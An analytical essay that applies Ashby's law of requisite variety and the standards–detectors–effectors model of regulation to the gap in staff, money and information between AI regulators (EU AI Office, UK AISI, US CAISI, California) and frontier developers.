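# The capacity gap between AI regulators and frontier developers, seen as a problem of requisite variety

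## Variety, and the law that a regulator needs enough of it

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and small public bodies are responsible for overseeing them. Writers on AI governance often complain that these bodies have too few experts, too little information and too little speed, but this doesn't establish how much capacity would be enough. The law of requisite variety, a theorem from cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations), addresses that question. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, derived it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) from little more than a table and some counting. Most of his examples come from biology and engineering, but by "regulator" he means anything that keeps some quantity within an acceptable range in spite of disturbances, so a thermostat, a brain and a ministry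 can all be regulators.

### Variety

The variety of a set is the number of elements in it that an observer can tell apart. A string of twelve letters that contains only a's, b's and c's has a variety of three. Variety is often expressed in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of this number, because bits can be added when the counts would have to be multiplied. Two possibilities make 1 bit, eight make 3 bits, a pack of 52 cards makes 5.7 bits, and a set whose elements are all alike has 0 bits. Ashby imagines a farmer who can tell eight breeds of chick apart but cannot sex them (3 bits), and his wife, who can sex them but knows nothing of breeds (1 bit). Together they can distinguish sixteen classes, or 4 bits.

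The variety of something depends on who is observing it. A semaphore signaller has two arms, and each can take eight positions, which gives 64 combinations. A distant observer who cannot tell one arm from the other sees only 36. Any claim about variety therefore needs to specify the observer.

Variety also shrinks when the parts of a system do not vary independently, which Ashby calls constraint. The three lamps in a traffic light could show eight combinations if each switched independently, but the British sequence uses four. Multiplying together the ways in which each part can vary therefore overstates a system's variety if some combinations never occur.

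### The game and the law

Ashby presents regulation as a game between two players. D, for disturbance, moves first by choosing a row of a table. A disturbance is anything that would push the outcome out of its acceptable range if nobody responded. R, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wins if that outcome is acceptable. Ashby assumes throughout that somebody outside the game has already decided which outcomes are acceptable. The table represents how the world turns a disturbance and a response into a result, which the regulator has to take as given.

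Little can be proved about R's chances when the table is arbitrary. In one of Ashby's tables, D has five moves and R has four, and R can always get the outcome a because every row contains it, but can never get c because no row does. To reach a general result, Ashby requires that no outcome appear twice in the same column. Then, if R keeps to one column, each disturbance produces a different outcome, so R has to change its move whenever D does to keep the outcome the same.

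The law follows by counting. Suppose the table has r rows and c columns. An outcome can appear at most once in each column, so it appears at most c times in the whole table, and it can therefore serve for at most c of the rows. To cover all r rows, R needs at least r/c different outcomes. In logarithms, with V(D) for the variety of the disturbances, V(R) for that of the responses and V(O) for that of the outcomes:

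V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

If the disturbances are fixed, only more variety in the responses can lower this floor. Ashby's short version was that variety can destroy variety.

### Eight disturbances and four responses

The table below has eight disturbances (3 bits) and four responses (2 bits), and no letter appears twice in a column. Bold type marks the regulator's choice in each row.

| Disturbance | α | β | γ | δ |
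|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **a** | h | g | f |
| 2 | b | **a** | h | g |
| 3 | c | b | **a** | h |
| 4 | d | c | b | **a** |
| 5 | **e** | d | c | b |
| 6 | f | **e** | d | c |
| 7 | g | f | **e** | d |
| 8 | h | g | f | **e** |

The regulator can produce outcome a against disturbances 1 to 4, using each column once. The last four rows contain no a, so it must accept a second outcome, and e is available in all four. That leaves two outcomes, or 1 bit of variety, which equals the 3 bits in the disturbances minus the 2 bits in the regulator's choices. No other choice of columns leaves fewer outcomes.

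There are two ways to bring the number of outcomes down to one. The regulator can double its responses to eight. If the four new columns continue the pattern, with the fifth column's *a* in row 5, the sixth's in row 6 and so on, the regulator can get outcome *a* every time (3 − 3 = 0 bits). Or somebody can halve the disturbances. If disturbances 5 to 8 no longer occur, the four original responses are enough (2 − 2 = 0 bits).

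Neither remedy is guaranteed to work, because the variety that the law requires is necessary for full regulation but not sufficient. Four new columns would not help a regulator that wants outcome a if none of them contained an a in the last four rows. Similarly, removing disturbances 2, 4, 6 and 8 instead of 5 to 8 would also halve the number of disturbances, but rows 1 and 5 have no letter in common, so the regulator would still be left with two outcomes.

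Outcomes can vary little and still be bad. A regulator that chooses its responses differently in the table above can hold the outcomes to b and f, which is also 1 bit of variety but is useless if only a is acceptable. If a and e are both acceptable, four responses are enough. How demanding the law is depends a good deal on how many outcomes are acceptable.

The condition about columns matters just as much. Ashby relaxes it to allow each outcome to appear up to k times in a column, and the floor then drops:

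V(O) ≥ V(D) − log₂ k − V(R)

If every outcome appeared twice in each column of an eight-by-four table, the floor would be 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 bits, and four responses could in principle be enough. The repeats represent disturbances that have the same effect whether or not anybody distinguishes between them. In Ashby's biological example, a tortoise's shell turns a great variety of blows and bites into the same negligible disturbance of the tissue inside, and the tortoise does not have to do anything. A fencer without armour has to watch his opponent and meet each thrust with its own parry. The law constrains regulators most when they are in the fencer's position.

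Ashby presents the law as a theorem about possible arrangements of letters in a rectangular table, so no experiment could refute it, just as no experiment could show that three objects form the corners of a square. But it can be wrong to assume that a real situation has a table of the required kind, and whether the oversight of AI companies has one needs separate argument.

### The regulator as a channel

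The tabular version treats all disturbances alike. Ashby gives a second version for disturbances that arrive over time with different frequencies. It uses entropy, the measure of average uncertainty from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which equals the variety in bits when all the possibilities are equally likely. H(D) is the entropy of the disturbances, and H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known. The condition on columns becomes H(O|R) ≥ H(D|R), which means that, given the response, the outcomes are at least as uncertain as the disturbances.

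- H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R), since both sides equal the joint entropy of D and R.
- By the condition, the right-hand side is at most H(R) + H(O|R), which is the joint entropy of R and O and so cannot exceed H(R) + H(O).
- Hence H(O) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

The new term is H(R|D). It is zero when the disturbance fully determines the response, and the floor is then H(D) − H(R), as before. When the response is partly arbitrary, the term is positive and the floor rises. If a regulator faced the eight disturbances above, all equally likely, and chose among its four columns by tossing two coins, H(R) and H(R|D) would both be 2 bits. The floor would be the full 3 bits, the same as if the regulator had only one response. Having many powers therefore helps a regulator only to the extent that its choice among them depends on what has happened.

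One can describe a regulator as a communication channel that runs from the disturbance to the point where the response takes effect. Its capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity to carry information. Ashby (1958), in *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems*, explained that he noticed the law's relation to Shannon's tenth theorem only after finding the law. Under that theorem, a correction channel can remove no more noise from a message than the amount of information the channel can carry. In regulation, the disturbance corresponds to the noise and the regulator to the correction channel.

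An exercise in the 1956 book uses the channel version of the law to show that a regulator can fail either by taking in too little information or by sending out too little. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, or ten million in all. His intelligence comes through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. That gives him 576,000 bits a day, under 6% of what he would need for complete regulation. He can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day, so he would fall far short even with perfect intelligence. The exercise somewhat overstates his difficulty, since it treats every enemy manoeuvre as needing its own reply. Ashby's other examples show the same two kinds of failure, with a driver who can't see well through a rain-covered windscreen and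 a ship that can't steer properly because its rudder is stuck. Students of government regulation make a similar division between detectors and effectors.

### Amplifiers and attenuators

Ashby himself applied the law to Hitler's control over Germany. People commonly called that control total, but Ashby wrote that by the law it amounted to one man-power and no more. He added that the future would have to test whether this was true. His conclusion looks odd because it treats the dictator as the entire regulator. A ruler with ministries, police and informers has many other people working for him, so the variety that counts is that of the whole apparatus.

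In his 1973 CBC Massey Lectures, *Designing Freedom*, Stafford Beer, a British operations researcher who applied cybernetics to management and government, explained two ways to change the balance between a regulator and what it regulates. According to Strix Research's summary, Beer held that one can attenuate the variety of the system or amplify the variety of the regulator, and that every working institution does some of both. A department store attenuates the variety of its customers by sorting them into departments, and it amplifies its own by employing many salespeople. An insurance company attenuates heavily by fitting each customer to a category instead of dealing with his unique case. Beer complained that institutions had put their computers on the wrong side of this balance, using them to carry on the old paperwork more elaborately when they could have let managers see how the whole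 system was behaving. He also applied the idea to voters, telling his listeners that an occasional vote "is not a big enough variety amplifier", a passage quoted in shiftN's *Stafford Beer's Designing Freedom*.

Here, an amplifier is a measure that increases a regulator's effective range of observation or response, which raises V(R) in Ashby's formula. An attenuator is a measure that reduces the variety the regulator has to deal with, which lowers V(D).

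An amplifier at one end of the channel may do little if the other end is narrower. In the eight-by-four table, the regulator already sees all eight disturbances perfectly, so better instruments would not reduce its two outcomes to one. Now suppose it has eight responses, but its instruments cannot separate disturbance 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on. It has to give the same response to both members of a pair, so it can use at most four of its eight responses. Since no column repeats an outcome, each pair yields two different outcomes whichever response it chooses.

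Some attenuators, such as rules and physical barriers, prevent certain disturbances, which removes the rows for those disturbances from the table. Others are filters, which limit what the regulator looks at but don't stop the disturbances from happening.

The table shows the difference between preventing disturbances and not examining them. If disturbances 5 to 8 are prevented, four responses hold the outcome at a. Suppose instead that all eight continue, but the regulator examines only 1 to 4 and uses response α for everything else. It still gets a in every case it examines, but the other cases produce e, f, g and h. That makes five different outcomes, whereas a regulator that examined all eight disturbances with the same four responses could have held the number to two. In both situations, the regulator's own staff would see four kinds of disturbance, four responses and a clean record.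 Someone would have to look for disturbances beyond those four to tell the situations apart.

Filters can also group cases together, as the insurance company does, and the damage then depends on which cases share a group. Suppose the regulator sorts the eight disturbances into four categories and gives each category one response. If it pairs 1 with 5, 2 with 6, 3 with 7 and 4 with 8, it loses nothing, because the best response is the same for both cases in each pair. If it pairs 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6 and 7 with 8, the best it can do is four outcomes. A good classification groups cases that call for the same response, and the regulator needs to know a fair amount about the table to draw one up.

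Regulators filter because they cannot inspect everything. Filtering frees capacity for the remaining cases, which is a gain if the excluded cases are harmless. But it does not lower V(D), so counting a filter as prevention mistakes a narrower field of view for a smaller task. A measure can be partly a filter and partly prevention. A ban, for example, prevents an activity to the extent that people obey it. When people disobey it, the ban only moves the activity to where inspectors are not looking.

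### Acting on the disturbance and acting on the error

So far the regulator has seen D's move before choosing its own. This assumes an order of events that Ashby spells out, in which a disturbance threatens, the regulator receives it and forms a response, the two act together on the world, and an outcome follows. A mouse regulates this way when it reacts to a cat's threat and reaches its hole before the claws arrive. The sequence works only if the regulator completes its move before the outcome starts to form.

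Many regulators cannot do this. A thermostat in a water bath gets no information that someone is about to put a cold flask into the water, so it reacts only once the temperature has begun to fall. Similarly, the body makes more red blood cells at high altitude after a long shortage of oxygen. Ashby calls a regulator error-controlled when it gets information about a disturbance only through the effect the disturbance has already had on the outcome.

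An error-controlled regulator, whose response depends only on the outcome, can never be perfect, and under the rules of the game it cannot reduce the number of outcomes at all. If two disturbances led to the same outcome, they would meet the same response, and one column would contain that outcome twice, which the condition forbids. So every disturbance must have its own outcome, and eight disturbances produce eight outcomes however many responses the regulator has.

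Ashby also explains the reason in terms of information. He compares the temperature records of two water baths after a day of similar disturbances. The better bath is the one whose record shows no sign of the disturbances. But an error-controlled regulator has only that record to work from, so the better it keeps the outcome constant, the more it blocks the information it needs to make corrections.

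In practice, thermostats work well because temperature changes gradually. When bath water cools slightly, the heater comes on before the bath gets cold. Similarly, an animal can pass through many stages of dehydration before it dies of thirst, and a drink at the halfway point saves its life. In such cases, small errors give the regulator the information it needs to prevent large ones. This requires that harm come in degrees and that the regulator have time to reverse a small error before it becomes a large one.

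Faster transmission can sometimes let a regulator that waits for errors act before they occur. Ashby mentions merchants who sent word by cable so that a port could prepare for a perishable cargo before the ship arrived. Without such a warning, a regulator that waits for errors will always be too late if the first error is already outside the acceptable range, no matter how many responses it has ready.

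## Regulatory regimes as control systems: standards, detectors and effectors

Ashby's regulator is a single player that sees a disturbance, chooses a response and carries it out, after someone outside the game has decided which outcomes are acceptable. Governments usually divide these tasks, so a parliament may write a rule, an agency may look for breaches, and a court may decide whether to punish one. Scholars of regulation have borrowed the cybernetic account of control to describe such arrangements. They usually study a regulatory regime, the whole set of rules, bodies and practices that controls a given risk.

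### Hood's tools of government

Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, produced one of the best-known versions. In *Tools of Government*, Hood (1983) separated the tools a government uses to act on the world, its effectors, from those it uses to learn what is happening, its detectors. He had worked at York with Andrew Dunsire, who used cybernetics to study how control over administration works. Page and McLean (2025), in *Christopher Hood*, a memoir for the British Academy, describe Dunsire as a major influence on both what Hood studied and how he studied it.

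Hood sorted the tools by the resource that a government draws on, and each resource can serve both purposes:

- Nodality is a government's position at the centre of a network of information. A public warning about a product is an effector of this kind, and a hotline for complaints is a detector.
- Authority is the power to give binding instructions and to demand information. A ban is an effector, and a duty to report accidents is a detector.
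- Treasure is money. A government can pay people to change what they do, or pay for research that tells it something.
- Organisation is the government's own staff. Engineers who make a dangerous site safe are an effector, and inspectors are a detector.

A government can therefore be well equipped to observe but badly equipped to act, or the reverse. According to Page and McLean, Hood asked whether collecting tools was any more useful than collecting stamps, and concluded that the scheme's main value was in making sense of a complicated subject.

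### The three components of a regime

A government that can observe and act still needs something to compare its observations with. Colin Scott, a law professor at University College Dublin, includes this element when he describes Hood's contribution. Scott, in *Regulating the Public Sector*, refers to a "cybernetic trio of detectors, directors and effectors", in which the directors hold the standard. Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin (2001), in *The government of risk*, named the components by what they do:

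- Standard-setting specifies the state of affairs that the regime aims for, such as a limit on pesticide residues in drinking water.
- Information-gathering is the work of detectors, such as laboratories that sample the water.
- Behaviour-modification is the work of effectors, such as a fine for the water company.

Scott, in *Regulation in the Age of Governance*, explains that monitoring compares what is happening with the goal, and that a difference triggers action to correct it. A thermostat does the same with a dial, a thermometer and a heater.

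Standard-setting also determines how good the detectors have to be. A rule against "unsafe" AI models triggers no action until somebody decides which test results count as unsafe. If the standard is that a model must not help a novice make a weapon, the detectors have to distinguish a model that gives real help from one that repeats a textbook.

Hood and colleagues used the components to compare nine British regimes for risks including dangerous dogs, radon gas in homes, released paedophiles and accidents on local roads. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* reports that the regimes differed substantially even within one country. The review finds the book especially interesting because it covers what regulators do in practice as well as the rules on paper. The distinction between rules and practice matters because, as Scott observes, scholars of regulation had long noticed a tendency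 to introduce new norms without the means to enforce them.

### Why one weak component limits the others

A regulatory regime, like the general in Ashby's example, is limited by its capacity to detect or its capacity to respond, whichever is smaller. An inspectorate that can distinguish sixteen kinds of breach (4 bits) but can only warn a firm or close it (1 bit) would gain nothing from better inspection.

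The British regime for released paedophiles had the opposite problem. Hood and Rothstein (2001), in *Risk regulation under pressure*, found that the state had no duty to collect systematic information on where these ex-offenders lived or what risk they posed. The police, probation officers, housing officials and social workers could all act against a dangerous individual, but they had only patchy information and rarely shared it. The Sex Offenders Act of 1997 supplied the missing detector by requiring the police to record names and addresses.

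Some of the difficulty then moved elsewhere. Agencies exchanged more information and adopted formal checklists for assessing risk, but officials told Hood and Rothstein that the checklists also gave them a defence if a registered offender committed another crime. A few local authorities refused to house ex-offenders. There was also a worry that telling the public who was on the register would provoke vigilantes and drive ex-offenders into hiding, so that using the information would destroy it. Hood and Rothstein were studying how organisations respond to demands for openness, so their study does not show how much abuse the register prevented.

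Effectors were the weak point in parts of Irish regulation. Scott's *Regulating Everything* describes concerns that agencies had few options between informal warnings and drastic sanctions such as withdrawing a licence. The Consumer Protection Act 2007 gave Ireland's National Consumer Agency several steps in between. It could give advice, accept written undertakings, issue compliance notices and prohibition orders, and prosecute minor offences. Counted as one response each, these five options give 2.3 bits of variety, compared with 1 bit for a choice between a warning and a drastic sanction. Scott notes, however, that agencies in many countries use their formal powers sparingly.

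The weakest component limits a regime only when the parts depend on one another in sequence. A regime with several independent detectors or effectors can be stronger than any one of them. Irish consumers, for example, can sue companies for damages without involving the agency, which gives the regime a second effector if the agency does nothing.

### Hybrid controls

Legal rules, inspectors and fines are only one way to provide standards, detectors and effectors. Murray and Scott (2002) identified four forms of control in *Controlling the new media*, their study of the internet, digital broadcasting and mobile telephony. They built on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's argument that law, social norms, markets and architecture (including software code) all constrain behaviour. They thought Lessig dealt mainly with standards and said too little about how each form gathers information and changes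 behaviour.

Under hierarchy, officials or other authorities make formal rules, monitor compliance and enforce them. Under community control, the standards are social norms, people notice breaches in everyday dealings, and they punish offenders with disapproval or ostracism. Under competition, many separate buyers judge price and quality, and their combined decisions reward or punish the seller. Under design, somebody builds the standard into an object or system. For example, once someone has decided where to put a parking bollard, it stops every car without further action by an official.

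A regime can use any of these four forms alone or in combination, which makes fifteen possible arrangements. One of the pairs is "enforced self-regulation", in which the state requires firms to write their own standards and sometimes to enforce them too.

Murray and Scott use a dispute over internet addresses to show the value of combining forms of control. People registered the names of well-known companies and offered to sell them to those companies at a profit. Other internet users condemned these "cybersquatters", but being ostracised online did not affect the cybersquatters' everyday lives. Courts could intervene, but sometimes struggled to enforce their orders across borders. The first dispute policy required the complainant to get a court order, and buying the name was often cheaper. ICANN, the non-profit body that later ran the system, made everyone who registered a name agree by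 contract to inexpensive online arbitration. The community had supplied the standard, and the contract added an effector that reached every registrant in every country. Murray and Scott thought the arrangement worked well against cybersquatting, but accepted that some trade mark holders were using it to take names from legitimate owners.

They say their argument applies the law of requisite variety, because varied activities need varied bases for control. That claim is looser than Ashby's result. The fifteen forms are options for whoever designs a regime, whereas V(R) is the variety of responses that a regime can give to different disturbances once it exists. A bollard works like the tortoise's shell. It treats every car alike, so its responses have no variety.

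The legal scholar Karen Yeung applied the three components to regulation by computer. Yeung (2018), in *Algorithmic regulation*, examined systems that continually collect data about an activity and use it to manage risk or alter behaviour. She found two options at each component:

- The standard can be fixed, or the system can adapt it.
- Monitoring can rely on historic data, or on predictions from inferred data.
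- The system can carry out the sanction automatically, or recommend one to a person.

Two options for each of three components give eight possible forms. Yeung also divides the systems into reactive and pre-emptive ones. Like Ashby's error-controlled regulator, a reactive system has to wait for something to go wrong. A pre-emptive system can respond earlier, but it depends on its predictions and will sometimes act against people who would have done no harm.

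### The developer's controls and the state's controls

Yeung studies regulation by algorithms, which Ulbricht and Yeung (2021), in *Algorithmic regulation*, describe as the sustained and intentional use of algorithmic decisions to influence behaviour or manage risk. A government that regulates an AI company also has to oversee systems of this kind. For example, a filter that checks each request to a chatbot and blocks those that seem to ask for help with a weapon is an algorithmic regulator with a fixed standard and automatic execution. The company runs this filter along with other controls on its own model.

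Oversight of a frontier developer has two levels. At the lower level, the developer controls its model. It decides which capabilities and behaviours are tolerable, tests the model and monitors its use, and responds to problems by retraining the model, adding safeguards or delaying its release. At the upper level, the state regulates these controls. It sets requirements for them, checks whether the developer meets those requirements, and acts if it does not.

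The two levels face different disturbances. A user who tries to get instructions for a weapon is a disturbance for the developer. For the state, the disturbance is a failure in the developer's arrangements, such as a test that misses a dangerous capability or a release that breaks the company's own rules.

Hood and Rothstein describe similar regimes in other industries, which oblige companies to operate "first-line controls" under a regulator's general oversight. Scott notes that food producers' internal safety arrangements shape their behaviour alongside the legal rules. Scott calls it "meta-regulation" when governments steer the capacities for control that already exist in firms and elsewhere, and rely less on direct command.

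The arrangement reduces what the state has to deal with. If the developer's controls are sound, the state does not need a response for every way a model can misbehave. It only needs to recognise the ways the controls can fail, which may be far fewer. But a hazard that the developer's tests miss will not appear in its reports either. If the state relies on those reports, the arrangement filters the hazard out of what the state sees without controlling it.

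The 2008 financial crisis is a warning for regulators who rely on firms' internal controls. Scott notes that many of the firms involved failed spectacularly even to achieve their own private goals. He suggests that both firms and state agencies lacked understanding more than control. Stricter supervision of a firm's internal controls would not have helped much if neither side understood the risk. A state can depend less on the developer by placing its own detectors at the lower level, for instance by testing the model itself, but it then needs people who can do that work.

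### Four arrangements for frontier AI

The table shows who performs each function in four arrangements that apply to frontier developers, as of October 2026. "Empty" means that no public body has a specific legal power to perform that function for frontier models. The cell also lists any powers that cover AI only incidentally.

| Arrangement | Standard-setting | Detectors | Effectors |
|---|---|---|---|
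| EU: the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | The EU's legislators wrote the duties. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that fills in the detail. | The European Commission's AI Office receives documents and incident reports and can evaluate models. A scientific panel can send it alerts. | The Commission can require changes, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. |
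| UK: the AI Security Institute (AISI) and sector regulators | **Empty.** Sector regulators apply existing law to uses of AI in their own fields. | AISI tests models that developers agree to share. | **Empty.** Sector regulators can act on uses within their remits. |
| California: the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | The legislature requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Each developer writes its own. | The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. **No state body tests models.** | The Attorney General can sue for civil penalties. |
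| US federal arrangement | **Empty.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works on voluntary guidelines, and companies have made voluntary commitments. | CAISI tests models by agreement with developers. | **Empty.** General powers remain, such as the Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive practices. |

Only the EU arrangement has a public body with specific legal powers in every column. Even there, a filled cell shows only who may perform a function. How well they perform it depends on staff, money and whether the Commission uses its powers, some of which apply only from August 2026.

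The British and Californian arrangements have nearly opposite gaps. Britain's detector, AISI, examines the models directly, but if it finds a serious problem, it has to rely on the developer to fix it. The effector is the developer's own, at the lower level. California has an effector with legal force, but its detectors pick up mainly what developers report and employees disclose. The Attorney General can act against a company that breaks its own published framework, but has little to sue over if the company writes a weak framework and follows it.

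The US federal system resembles the British one: testing depends on developers' agreement, and no authority has a specific power to stop a dangerous model's release. Federal testing and Californian enforcement might complement each other, as both apply to many of the same companies. But they would form one control loop only if CAISI's findings reached the Attorney General and concerned a duty the Attorney General can enforce, and neither is guaranteed.

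### The same three parts under other names

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, reached the same division without the cybernetic vocabulary. The paper has 24 authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and it notes that not every author endorses every claim. It proposes three "building blocks":

- Governments should support processes for developing and updating safety standards, with experts from industry, universities and civil society.
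- Regulators should have visibility into the development of frontier models, through voluntary or compulsory disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
- There should be mechanisms to ensure compliance, which could range from voluntary certification through penalties to licensing.

"Frontier AI Regulation" (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposes standard-setting processes, registration and reporting requirements, and mechanisms to ensure compliance, which correspond to the standards, detectors and effectors of a control system. Anderljung and colleagues also point out that the three depend on each other, since standards help only if developers comply with them, and every enforcement measure needs adequate information.

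The paper's reasons why frontier AI is hard to regulate can be read as problems for detectors and effectors. Detectors struggle because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and a general-purpose model can do so many things that testing all of them is nearly impossible. The developer's effectors struggle because users find ways around a model's safeguards, and because models spread beyond the developer's control. Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week people had posted the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. An order to Meta could not have recalled those copies, so an effector may not work unless it acts before the weights are out.

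Anderljung and colleagues are more willing to wait than the loop model might suggest. In 2023 they thought governments could already encourage standards and seek more visibility, but that licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They worried that premature rules would lock in poor requirements and burden research, including safety research. A regime can therefore leave an effector cell empty on purpose, but it then relies on its detectors to show when to fill it. In Britain and at the US federal level, those detectors depend largely on the consent of the companies being examined.

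### Criticisms of the loop model

The owner of a thermostat can set its goal, but the goals of a regulatory regime are usually in dispute, and the people who run its parts may be pursuing different ones. Scott argues that legislatures, agencies and courts are unlikely to approach a regime's objectives in the same way. If breaking a regulatory rule is a crime, for example, the agency wants to change behaviour, while the court has to protect the defendant and insist on proof beyond reasonable doubt. Knowing this, agencies tend to prosecute only the cases that courts are likely to approve of. Agencies may also have goals that nobody wrote into the regime, as with the officials whose checklists protected them from blame.

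The law of requisite variety takes the acceptable outcomes as given, but people disagree about how much risk is worth taking for the benefits of AI. Anderljung and colleagues call it a difficult challenge to design a regime that neither stifles innovation nor moves too slowly. Two observers with the same facts about a regulator could therefore reasonably disagree about whether its capacity is adequate.

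Control is also spread over more actors than the model suggests. According to Scott, the United States is exceptional in often giving a single agency the power to make rules, monitor and impose sanctions. Most rich democracies divide these functions among legislatures, ministries, agencies, courts and private bodies. Scott concludes that regulatory agencies tend to have too little power and too much accountability, the reverse of the usual complaint, and that the public expects more of them than they can deliver.

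Some legal theorists go further, including Gunther Teubner, whose work Scott summarises. Teubner holds that law, politics and the economy are largely closed systems that each interpret outside events in their own terms. On this view, a new law may have no effect on the activity it addresses, damage that activity, or distort the law itself. If so, an instruction can change its meaning as it passes from one component to the next, much as noise corrupts a message. The claim seems too strong as a general rule, since Scott also reports that contract law and market exchange fit together reasonably well in many countries. It is plausible as a warning about particular regimes, especially those where courts have to apply technical standards written for engineers.

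Perhaps the most serious objection is that companies, unlike the disturbances in Ashby's table, study the regulator and adapt to it. Hood and the health policy scholar Gwyn Bevan found that organisations in the English health service gamed their targets. Page and McLean attribute part of the problem to the assumption that good performance on the measured activities stood for good performance overall. They connect Hood's later work on public spending with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being valid once it becomes a target. A developer that knows which tests a regulator will run could similarly improve its model's results on those tests without making the model safer elsewhere.

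Companies can also move out of a regulator's reach, which Murray and Scott call regulatory arbitrage. One of their examples is broadcasters that relocate to another country to escape strict rules at home. In terms of Ashby's table, firms that adapt will seek out the rows for which the regulator has no good response. A regulator that could cope with random disturbances may therefore still do badly when firms choose the disturbances.

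Bevan and Hood recommended unpredictable, random audits to counter gaming. This is compatible with Ashby's finding that arbitrary responses make a regulator worse, because an agency can choose at random which company to inspect, or which tests to run, and still base everything it does afterwards on what the inspectors find.

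## How large the gap is in staff, money and information

An agency that wants to run random audits needs inspectors, money to pay them, and access to what they inspect. Complaints about weak regulators often lump these needs together. For example, *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, lists tight budgets, trouble attracting technical staff and legal barriers to proprietary information side by side. These problems are worth considering separately because each weakens a different part of a regime, and fixing one may do little for the others.

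### Experts, money and facts

A shortage of experts affects a regulator's detectors first, because somebody has to design tests for a model, run them, and judge whether the developer's account of its own results is believable. The shortage also affects standard-setting. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, argued in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that only people who know how companies train and deploy models can write rules that apply pressure in the right places.

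A regulator needs money for staff, computing time and legal work, so a shortage of money can weaken any of its components. In Britain it seems to weaken the effectors. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces discrimination law, and its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that resources were the greatest hurdle in regulating AI. According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026), regulators told the committee that the law already covers most AI-related discrimination, but a lack of capacity makes much of their enforcement reactive. That makes them similar to Ashby's error-controlled regulator.

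Some facts are available only from the developer, such as how a model behaved in internal tests or how often users got round its safeguards. Without them the detectors have little to work on, and a regulator can't obtain them just by hiring people. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to the Mythos and Fable models of the frontier developer Anthropic before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute. If so, more staff would not have helped AISI test that model.

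The EU has tried to close this deficit by law. The European Commission says companies must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Since 2 August 2026, it has also had the power to compel them to provide information and access to models. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates the first formal requests to 29 August. Some concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

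Legal powers also have limits, because one jurisdiction's law does little to obtain information or a model that another government is withholding. The EU needed months to test Mythos after US export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express.

The deficits can also make each other worse. Von Knebel points out that understaffed regulators come to depend on information from the firms they regulate. A firm can then select the evidence that suits it, or overwhelm the agency with complicated documents. Mandatory disclosure therefore helps a regulator only to the extent that its staff can check what firms disclose.

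### The figures

Official sources confirm some of the available figures better than others. A Commission official gave the most detailed staff breakdown for the EU AI Office in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports a similar count, which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave in reply to an MEP's question. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish news article in Dagens PS, includes an outside estimate of how many people the work needs.

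The American figures come from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, which reports an exchange at a congressional hearing in July 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) is an official source for the new funding for Britain's AISI. The figure for AISI's annual budget is less certain because it comes from an opinion column in Mint, an Indian business newspaper. The column also says that AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025, which would fit a settlement of a little under four years at that annual budget.

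| Body | Measure | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | All staff | About 145 | Summer 2026 | Tech Policy Press |
| EU AI Office | Unit that evaluates frontier models | 36, 38 or "over 40" | Mid-2026 | Stan; Tech Policy Press; Pisonero Hernández |
| EU AI Office | Regulation and compliance unit | 34 | Summer 2026 | Tech Policy Press |
| EU AI Office | Additional posts proposed | 38 | Summer 2026 | Tech Policy Press |
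| EU AI Office | Staff probably needed to supervise the most powerful models | Over 150 | August 2026 | Dagens PS |
| UK AISI | All staff | About 250, of whom about 90 technical | August 2025 | Transformer |
| UK AISI | Annual budget | About £66 million | 2026 | Mint |
| UK AISI | Additional investment | £120 million, period not stated | October 2026 | HM Treasury |
| UK EHRC | Annual budget for all its work | £17.1 million | Unchanged since 2012 | Computer Weekly |
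| US CAISI | Annual budget | $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | FedScoop |
| US CAISI | Annual budget in a pending bill | $20 million | July 2026 | FedScoop |
| US CAISI | Annual budget the bill's sponsor thinks necessary | Close to $100 million | July 2026 | FedScoop |
| EU AI Office | Advertised salaries | $55,000 to $120,000 | 2025 | Transformer |
| Frontier developers | Pay packages for technical staff | Often over $1 million | 2025 | Transformer |

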